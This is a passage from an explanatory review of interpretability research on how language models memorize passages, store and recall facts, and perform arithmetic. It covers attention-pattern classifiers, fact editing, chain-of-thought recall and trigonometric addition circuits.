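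Dentan and colleagues tested 54 ways of dividing the passages and ranked them by the F1 of their worst category. The best division had three categories, with a lowest F1 of 89.0%. A passage counts as guessed if it is template text or if its continuation overlaps with the prompt by about half or more. It counts as recalled if it is extractable but not guessed, and everything else counts as not memorized. Three categories are easier to tell apart than four, but that doesn't explain all of the improvement over the old division. On a scale where random guessing scores 0% and perfect classification 100%, the new division scores 83.6% and the old one about 53%.

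The best divisions did not use duplicate counts. Dentan and colleagues conclude that a text must be repeated to some extent to be memorized verbatim, but that more repetition does not change how the model recalls it. On their account, a licence with a thousand copies and an obscure passage with a few dozen would produce the same kind of attention pattern.

Their own results suggest a small difference. One division they tested separated recalled passages with more than five copies from those with five or fewer. If the attention patterns of these two groups were identical, no classifier could score above 50% on both. The lowest F1 in that division was 69.1%, so the patterns contain some information about repetition, though possibly only because repeated and rare passages tend to be about different things. The classifiers also had no access to the MLP layers, where repeated and rare text could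 differ in ways that don't appear in attention patterns.

### Which parts of the model are involved

Dentan and colleagues traced which attention scores their classifiers relied on. In the Pythia model with 12 billion weights, the evidence for guessed text came mostly from the lower layers, which process the input first, and peaked at layer 6. There the important scores linked tokens in the continuation to matching parts of the prompt, as expected if the model was extending a pattern. The evidence for recalled text came from roughly the last six layers, where tokens attended mainly to the few tokens just before them. Following Huang and colleagues, the researchers suggest that the prompt triggers the retrieval of some tokens and the upper layers fill in the rest from their immediate neighbours.

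This picture would reconcile two earlier findings. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues found that memorized paragraphs produced larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did, meaning that the loss on them was more sensitive to changes in those weights. They also found one low-layer attention head that focused on rare tokens and seemed especially important for recitation. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025), Dentan and colleagues instead reported that switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation in their experiments and preserved performance on other tasks. They note that 54% of the passages in the earlier study were code, and suggest that its low-layer head was mainly helping the model guess.

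The evidence for this explanation is indirect because it shows what a classifier used to recognize recall, not what the language model needs to produce it. Removing parts of the model is a stronger test. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) looked for attention heads that could be removed without making a model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. The model could then complete 473 memorized sequences from 32 tokens, down from 5,540, and its predictions on the Wikipedia test improved slightly. Removing the same number of heads at random suppressed recitation even more but ruined the model's predictions.

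When the researchers used a different language test to choose the heads, they found a different set, and removing it also reduced recitation. Across three models and both tests, the reductions ranged from 44% to 94%. Recitation evidently depends on many heads, and exact recall is easier to disrupt than ordinary prediction. These results do not show that the heads store memorized text, because a modest loss of confidence at each of 32 tokens can be enough to break the sequence.

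Text may also remain in a model after the model stops reciting it. Huang and colleagues applied methods for suppressing memorized passages to a small GPT-Neo model, then varied the prompts by shifting their start or end or by replacing words with similar ones. After two of the methods, the original prompts still extracted 22% of the passages in full, and the varied prompts extracted 56%. The varied prompts had an advantage because their figure counts the best of about a thousand attempts per passage, but those attempts could succeed only if the model still held the text in some form.

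### What happens to memorized text during training

Researchers can learn little about how a model came to memorize a passage from its attention patterns after training. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorized passages through training and found a difference between repeated and rare text that Dentan and colleagues' method could not have detected. Their main experiments used a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. They compared recited and recollected passages with two control groups of passages that the finished model could not recite, one group of repeated passages and one of rare passages.

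Their method splits each training update into parts, such as the part due to one passage and the part due to the rest of the batch. The effect of one part on the loss for a given passage is

$$\text{change in loss} = -\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Phi, u)$$

Here *u* is that part of the update, and its length, ‖*u*‖, is how far it moves the weights. The gradient Φ, averaged over the step, points in the direction in which the loss on the passage rises fastest, and its length measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. The researchers call the cosine "alignment". Positive alignment lowers the loss on the passage, negative alignment raises it, and alignment near zero leaves it roughly unchanged.

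Self-alignment is the alignment between a passage and the weight update from training on it. It is below 1 partly because the training algorithm rescales the change to each weight. For most of training, it averaged about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the controls. Training on a memorized passage therefore moved the weights more directly towards reproducing it.

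The groups differed more sharply in how other training data affected them. From about step 256, very early in training, updates from other text had negative alignment with the recited passages, and the alignment became more negative until the end of the run. Other training was steadily overwriting these passages, especially in the lowest layers, so the model needed further copies to restore them. For recollected passages, the alignment stayed close to zero. Eichin and colleagues propose that the model retains rare passages without much repetition because it stores them in weight directions that other training seldom disturbs. The overwriting was weaker in larger models.

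These measurements come from only 32 passages in each group. Pythia's developers did not save the full state of the training algorithm, so the researchers simulated updates at saved points in the run, adding the passages to a batch of other text. They also could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the completions that the public list records as exact. Even so, at step 10,000, a simple classifier using both the alignment measures and the loss was 90.6% accurate at identifying which passages the finished model would memorize, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone.

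The contrast between recited and recollected passages may partly reflect how the researchers selected them. If other training overwrites a rare passage, the model has few chances to relearn it, so the finished model will probably be unable to recite it and the passage will not appear in the recollected group. That would explain why the rare passages in that group show little overwriting, even if the model initially stored rare and repeated text in the same way.

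The results of Eichin and colleagues are compatible with Dentan and colleagues' main claim, because a model could retrieve two passages by the same mechanism even if only one needed regular repetition to survive training. One of Eichin and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. When they disabled a single attention head in the first layer, the model could reproduce only 5 of the recited passages and 1 of the recollected ones, out of 64 in total, so both kinds of recall depended on that head. Disabling it also raised the loss on the control passages by about 0.25, which suggests that the model did not use the head only for memorized text. The researchers found no comparable head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

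The two studies are harder to reconcile on the role of the lower layers. Dentan and colleagues associate those layers with guessing, but Eichin and colleagues found memorization concentrated there even after removing code and repeating text from their sample. Model size may partly explain the difference, since Dentan and colleagues used models with at least 2.8 billion weights. It is also possible that the lower layers help to identify a passage and the upper layers produce its exact wording. Disabling an early head could then prevent recall even if the text was stored elsewhere.

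The two studies also disagree about whether rare memorized text is a separate category. Dentan and colleagues suspect that memorization from a few exposures is an illusion, while Eichin and colleagues treat it as real and try to explain why it lasts. Both relied on counts of exact copies, so the model may have seen a supposedly rare Bible verse in many other translations. Neither study could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of content, because the passages were already in the Pile. The Hubble models would allow a cleaner comparison, since Wei and colleagues randomly assigned duplicate counts to the passages they inserted.

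## How facts are stored, and why some are held more firmly

A stored fact, unlike a memorized passage, has to remain retrievable when the wording changes. To study recall, researchers usually use short prompts that name a subject, such as a person or a building, and ask for one of its attributes. They can describe in fair detail how a model gets from the name to the answer, but they disagree about where the model stores the fact and whether it holds one copy or several.

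### From a name to an answer

GPT-2-XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find the parts of the model responsible for such answers, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran each prompt three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but reset the model's internal state at one token and one layer to its value in the first run. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it restores:

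$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{noise, one state restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP layer's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention output recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

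Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how the answer gets from the name to the end of the prompt in GPT-2-XL and a larger model, GPT-J. In one of their examples, the models complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Attention heads in the early layers combine information from the name's tokens at the last one, "Music". MLP layers then add attributes of the company at that position. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so "is owned by" cannot affect this step, and the model adds many attributes regardless of which one the prompt goes on to ask for.

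The researchers saw these attributes by converting the state at the last token of the name into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, not counting common words. The rate was much lower before the first layer, so the model's layers added most of the attributes, chiefly the early MLP layers. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) points out that MLP layers also combine features already present, so recalling facts is only part of what they do.

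The relation (here, ownership) then passes to the last token of the prompt, and an attention head uses it to pick out the matching attribute. Geva and colleagues tested this order by blocking the last token's access to other parts of the prompt. Blocking access to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the remaining words cut it by 35% to 45%, mostly in earlier layers.

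In one study, which covered only facts that the models got right, an attention head extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions. The weights of these heads often linked subjects to attributes directly, so the MLP layers are probably not the only place where the models store facts. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), later research has found several recall mechanisms whose contributions add together.

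### An MLP layer as an associative memory

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares the layer to a memory made of keys and values. Each key in the first matrix responds to a pattern in the text, and the corresponding value in the second matrix raises the probability of the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

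Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a single associative memory instead of a set of separate entries. In its simplest form, a Hebbian memory, the matrix is a sum with one term for each fact:

$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}$$

Here the key $k_j$ is a list of numbers that represents a subject, and the value $v_j$ is a list that represents the answer. To look up a subject, the layer multiplies *W* by the subject's key. The answer is the value that best matches the result.

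Suppose that the keys for France, Japan and Spain are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and that the values for Paris, Tokyo and Madrid are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sum is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by each key gives the following scores.

| Key | Paris | Tokyo | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
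| Japan | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Spain | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The memory gets all three capitals right, but for Japan, Tokyo scores only 0.04 higher than Madrid because the keys for Japan and Spain are so similar. In a real layer, the values overlap as well, so each weight contributes to many facts.

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the margin as the amount by which the right answer outscores a competitor. A stored fact needs more than a barely positive margin, because attention heads deliver keys to the MLP layer imprecisely. If the key for Japan arrived as (0.75, 0.65), Madrid would score 0.99 and Tokyo 0.97. In their experiments, an MLP layer on its own gave the right answers as soon as all the margins were positive, but a transformer containing the layer recalled the facts reliably only when the margins were well above zero. A model could therefore store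 a fact and still give a neighbouring one when the prompt is slightly unusual.

Meng and colleagues tested the memory view by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, changes the second matrix of one MLP layer so that a subject's key returns a new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $k_*$ is the subject's key and $v_*$ is the new value. The matrix *C* records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and is used to find the change that disturbs other stored facts least. The researchers could use this method to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. In a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and the edits also worked on paraphrased prompts.

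*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that such edits change patterns of words rather than knowledge. Edited versions of GPT-2-XL and Llama 2 7B did much worse when a test used a synonym or reversed the statement. The failure on reversed statements is weak evidence, because models often can't reverse facts learned in ordinary training either. The failure on synonyms is stronger evidence, because a model whose knowledge of a subject had changed should give the new answer whichever name the test uses for that subject.

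Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculated the weights of fact-storing MLP layers without training them. They replaced the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer with an MLP built to hold different facts. The transformer then gave the new facts accurately, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. This shows that a transformer can keep its facts in a replaceable part, though it doesn't show that large trained models do.

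Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of example inputs and outputs, under a mild condition on the examples. The theorem applies equally to a layer that adds digits or checks grammar, so it can't show whether a trained layer looks up an answer or computes one.

### Attributes stored with the subject

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that the MLP layer selects facts instead of storing them. In their account, the list of numbers that represents a subject already contains all its attributes, added together, and the MLP layer picks out the one relevant to the prompt. They prove that a transformer can store *R* attributes for each of *N* subjects this way if the length of each list grows in proportion to *R* log *N*. The total number of weights is about the same as in the older account,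 but most of them are in the table of subjects.

They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 attributes per subject, the models memorized every fact when each subject was represented by a list of 128 numbers. When the researchers fixed these lists at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the models needed lists of at least 512 numbers.

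In a further test, the researchers invented new facts and, without training the model further, changed only the subjects' lists to match. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which it could not have done if a layer had stored the old ones. In models with lists too short to hold everything, between 78% and 84% of errors were other attributes of the right subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

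The evidence from large language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear formula for each type of attribute to predict the answer from a pretrained model's state at the last token of the subject. In three models, the formulas ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of facts from a Wikipedia benchmark, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that the attribute is present in the state, but not that the model uses it in this way. The formulas worked best in the middle and later layers, so early MLP layers may add the attributes and later ones select among them. If so, damage to a layer that selects attributes could affect recall of facts about every subject, even if the stored facts were intact.

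### What holds in newer models

Most of the early tracing used models from 2019 to 2021. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on newer ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, as in GPT-2-XL, early MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. The evidence for Qwen is mixed. Cutting off those attention outputs by Meng and colleagues' method made little difference, but setting them to zero did support the larger role for attention.

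Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to retrieve a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent the model's representation of Merkel from one layer directly to a later one and filled the skipped layers with the corresponding states for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. For most facts, the models needed several non-adjacent layers, and the answer was available by the early to middle part of the model.

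Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that produced the same answer, usually a longer and deeper one. This may explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where tracing locates it, since an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found a much more localized effect in Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 200 popular subjects, the researchers looked for the MLP neuron that responded most consistently to the name across different prompts. A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer; it responds to a pattern and adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's state. Nearly all of the top neurons were in the first six layers. When the researchers reversed and tripled the activity of one neuron for Barack Obama, a score for the model's recall of facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald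 Trump stayed at 0.996. They found effects specific to the subject for 131 of the 200.

They also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the subject's neuron at that position. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron. Misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages mostly activated the same neuron, which helps explain how a model can still recall a fact when the wording changes. The effects were weaker in the other six models they tested.

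These results fit those of Hochman and colleagues if the neuron identifies the subject and later layers supply the attributes. Suppressing the neuron would then block access to the facts without erasing them. So newer models broadly follow the same sequence of steps as older ones, but the layers and components involved vary by model family and by fact.

### Whether one stored fact serves every kind of question

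If a model stores a fact once, it should be able to use that fact in any kind of question it can handle. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this on 230 facts, such as capitals, official languages and the instruments that musicians play. They asked about each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false questions. To see when the model acquired each fact, they tested 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training.

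Let *E(f, t)* be the first version that reliably gets fact *f* right in format *t*. If all the formats draw on a shared store, then

$$E(f,t) \le \max\bigl(E(f,\bar{t}),\; E(\cdot,t)\bigr)$$

Here $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the first version that gets the fact right in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the first version that is competent in format *t*. For example, a model that can already complete "The capital of France is" should choose Paris in a multiple-choice question as soon as it can handle multiple choice. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. In the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, the failure rate was 50.3%.

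The researchers counted a model as competent in a format once it reliably got at least 25% of the facts right. It could still be getting up to three-quarters of them wrong, so some facts would appear late even if the formats shared a single store and the model was still learning the format. The prediction also held more often when a model first got a fact right by producing the answer (40% to 90% of facts in most other formats) than when it first did so by choosing or judging an answer (3% to 42%). Choosing Paris from four options takes less knowledge than producing it, so many of the failures may involve facts that the model had only partly learned.

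A second test, which doesn't use the 25% threshold, checks whether the difficulty of a fact and the difficulty of a format simply add up, as they should if retrieval worked the same way in every format. In the finished 7B model, some facts were unusually easy or hard in particular formats, and these interactions between fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation in scores.

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the components responsible, this time in OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that met three conditions. Removing the set had to damage the model's answer in that format. Restoring its activity had to recover the answer after the researchers hid the subject's name. Both interventions had to have little effect on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format.

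They found such sets in all four models. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the components for one format cut accuracy on the target fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Restoring the components' activity recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy.

The search looked for components specific to one format, so it shows that they exist but doesn't rule out shared ones. A shared store with a separate route to each kind of answer could produce the same result, because cutting one route would leave the others intact. Either way, a model can lose a fact in one format and keep it in the others.

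A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer, can recover some of the lost accuracy. Elhelo and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-9B with questions about which country a landmark is in. After they removed the components for the format they were testing, accuracy fell by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it wrote a chain of thought first. When they instead removed the components for whichever other format reduced accuracy most, direct answers lost at most 8%, while answers with a chain of thought lost 11% to 31%. Writing a chain of thought evidently lets the model use components that it would otherwise use for other formats.

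### Obscure facts and unusual questions

Language models do worse on facts about obscure subjects. Earlier studies, including those by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues, led many researchers to conclude that models lack the capacity to store such facts. Capacity is limited. A fact whose answer is one of 4,096 equally likely possibilities contains 12 bits. At the estimated 2 bits per weight for invented facts, it takes up six weights, so a model with 27 billion weights could hold about 4.5 billion such facts if it stored nothing else. A real fact takes up more weights if the model must also learn to recognize the subject.

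In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google and the Technion found that storage capacity is no longer the main problem for large models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply it when prompted with the Wikipedia text that preceded it, typically about 100 words. It counted as known if the model could usually answer four ordinary questions about it, two that followed the order of the original text and two that reversed it by asking for the subject.

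GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which were among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without a chain of thought, and 11% or 12% with one. Smaller models encoded fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not answer in any other way fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion.

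The definitions make the gap between encoding and recall look larger than it is. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test and question would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though the questions were no harder than the tests. But the tests overlap in what they measure, and there is more direct evidence of a gap, since GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded even when the question went in the original direction.

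Obscurity affected recall more than storage. The table compares facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages for Gemini-3-Pro.

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without a chain of thought | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain from a chain of thought, in percentage points | 11.3 | 20.1 |

Models do seem to recall obscure facts less reliably, although page views are only a rough guide to how many training documents mention a fact, and the stricter test of recall would widen any difference between the two groups. Merullo and colleagues also found that removing weight directions damaged rare relations more than common ones.

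Calderon and colleagues tested rewording separately by comparing questions close to the Wikipedia text with more natural versions. They found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, which supports the idea that models store facts apart from their exact wording. Reversing the direction of the question made more difference. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder, so the models could recognize the connection even when they couldn't produce the answer.

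The details in the Hubble models' invented biographies were much easier to recall from the rest of the biography than from the name alone. They too could be encoded without being known, as Calderon and colleagues define those terms.

### Recall that depends on a chain of thought

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a chain of thought greatly improved language models' recall of simple facts, such as the name of the club where Oasis first played. Recalling such a fact takes only one step, whereas a chain of thought is meant to help with problems that take several. The study tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, and drew up to 100 answers to each question. A chain of thought made it more likely that at least one of the answers was right, and in some cases nearly doubled that chance. Questions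 with several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, though the test included few of them.

Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, since every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on difficult factual questions rose from 20.6% without a chain of thought to 26.2% with the filler, and on simpler questions from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into a different mode. On the difficult questions, the gains shrank once the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens, and filler never helped as much as a real chain of thought.

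The content of the chain of thought matters as well, since lists of related facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length across both sets of questions. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but reached the right one when it listed the kings in order in its chain of thought. The researchers then took the facts from that chain, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest into a new prompt. The model answered correctly with its chain of thought switched off.

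Related facts can also mislead the model when it invents them. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in each chain. On the difficult questions, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for some of the difference. A smaller gap remained when they compared different chains for the same question.

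*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models don't produce their best chains of thought for recall by default, and that further training with rewards for correct answers can improve these chains. Their purpose is to help the model recall something it has already stored, so the most effective text doesn't have to be a logical argument or even make sense to a reader.

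A chain of thought can help a model recall an answer it has already stored, rather than reason its way to a new one. In Calderon and colleagues' study, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the more advanced models could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded, as one would expect if it mainly helped with retrieval. The recovered facts that were classed as not encoded could include answers the models inferred from other facts, as well as stored facts that the encoding tests had missed. The question about the king of Nepal requires both recall and reasoning, because the model has to remember the names and use their order to find the tenth.

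A model can store a fact that it can't recall directly, which complicates experiments that compare knowledge with reasoning. A closed-book test that requires direct answers will miss such facts, while a test that allows a chain of thought may count inferred answers as stored knowledge. The same uncertainty arises when researchers remove weights from a model. If the model then gets closed-book questions wrong, the edit may have erased the facts or only blocked direct recall, in which case a chain of thought can sometimes still retrieve them.

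## Whether arithmetic is looked up or computed

A language model that completes "36 + 59 =" with "95" may have stored that sum or worked it out, and accuracy alone can't show which. To find out, researchers test models on unfamiliar sums and interfere with parts of the computation.

| Hypothesis | Sums that were not in the training data | Damage to a few weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | The model fails or guesses | Some sums fail and others survive |
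| Partial heuristics, such as "the result is between 150 and 180" | The model is right when enough rules favour the answer | Sums that rely on the damaged rules become less reliable |
| A general procedure | The model does as well as on familiar sums | All sums suffer if a shared step fails |

The hypotheses can overlap, since a general procedure such as column addition may rely on a memorized table of one-digit sums.

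### A network that changes its method

Small networks trained on a single task show the clearest change from storage to computation. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that such networks could reach perfect accuracy on new examples long after fitting all their training examples. They called this delayed improvement grokking. It required more training when the training set was smaller.

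In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. Their one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round to 0 at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as a table of stored answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

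The method it had found treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

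Here *w* is the angle of one step, 30 degrees in the example. For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

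With only the 30-degree step, the right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. Adding a second wave with a step of 150 degrees raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbours' scores to 0. The next-highest answers, 0 and 4, score 1. The network Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five waves. Removing any of the five from its output raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%.

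The network changed more gradually than its accuracy did. For the first 1,400 passes, it only memorized. Over the next 8,000, it built the trigonometric method while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. During this period, removing the five waves harmed its predictions on the training pairs more and more, so it was already using the new method for sums it had memorized. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in the last phase, as the memorized solution disappeared. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at each training step and so favours solutions with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network never found the general method.

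Changing the training settings can also produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how the waves emerge from random starting weights in simpler two-layer networks.

Language models may not go through these phases. The small network trained thousands of times on the same few thousand pairs, and the delay disappeared when Nanda and colleagues gave it enough different pairs. Learning can also run in the opposite direction. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a model with 86 million weights on Indonesian texts that work through sums step by step. The model first learned to follow the written procedure and later began to retrieve intermediate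 results without computing them explicitly. It solved over 80% of problems that were not in its training data.

### Heuristic neurons

The evidence for partial heuristics comes from general-purpose language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the outputs of individual components with their outputs on other prompts to see which components affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads brought the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer there. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for most of the model's performance.

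Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, or to results with a particular remainder. No single rule gives the answer, but the number that fits the most rules can still get the highest score. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

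They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The heuristic hypothesis predicts this, since other heuristics still support the right answer. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced it to nearly zero.

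The model's mistakes are harder to interpret. If it failed because it lacked rules for certain sums, those sums should have fewer relevant neurons than the ones it gets right. Nikankin and colleagues found that the failed sums had more relevant neurons on average, but that those neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer. A general procedure working with imprecise numbers could fail in the same way.

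They also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. In versions of Pythia saved between steps 23,000 and 143,000 of training, the heuristic neurons appeared gradually, and switching them off damaged arithmetic in every version. They found no sign of a change in method like the one in the small network, although the model may have relied on stored answers before step 23,000, when it was still poor at arithmetic.

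### Numbers on a helix

Two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, also show signs of the trigonometric method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested them and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The researchers found that the internal state for a number *a* is close to

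$$h_a = C\,\bigl[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\bigr]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The matrix *C* converts these nine quantities into the model's much longer list of numbers. The first quantity grows with *a*, and the others trace circles as *a* increases. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the structure a generalized helix. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. The numbers 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but at different points on the line and on the circle with period 100.

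To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its internal state for that number with the helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's own state for the right number raised it by 8.34, while a polynomial curve with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of what the model uses for addition. It was a poorer description for some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

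In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the total, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they have shown only that these MLP layers receive the helices for both numbers and produce the helix for the total. A collection of heuristics could instead perform this calculation.

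### Two paths to one answer

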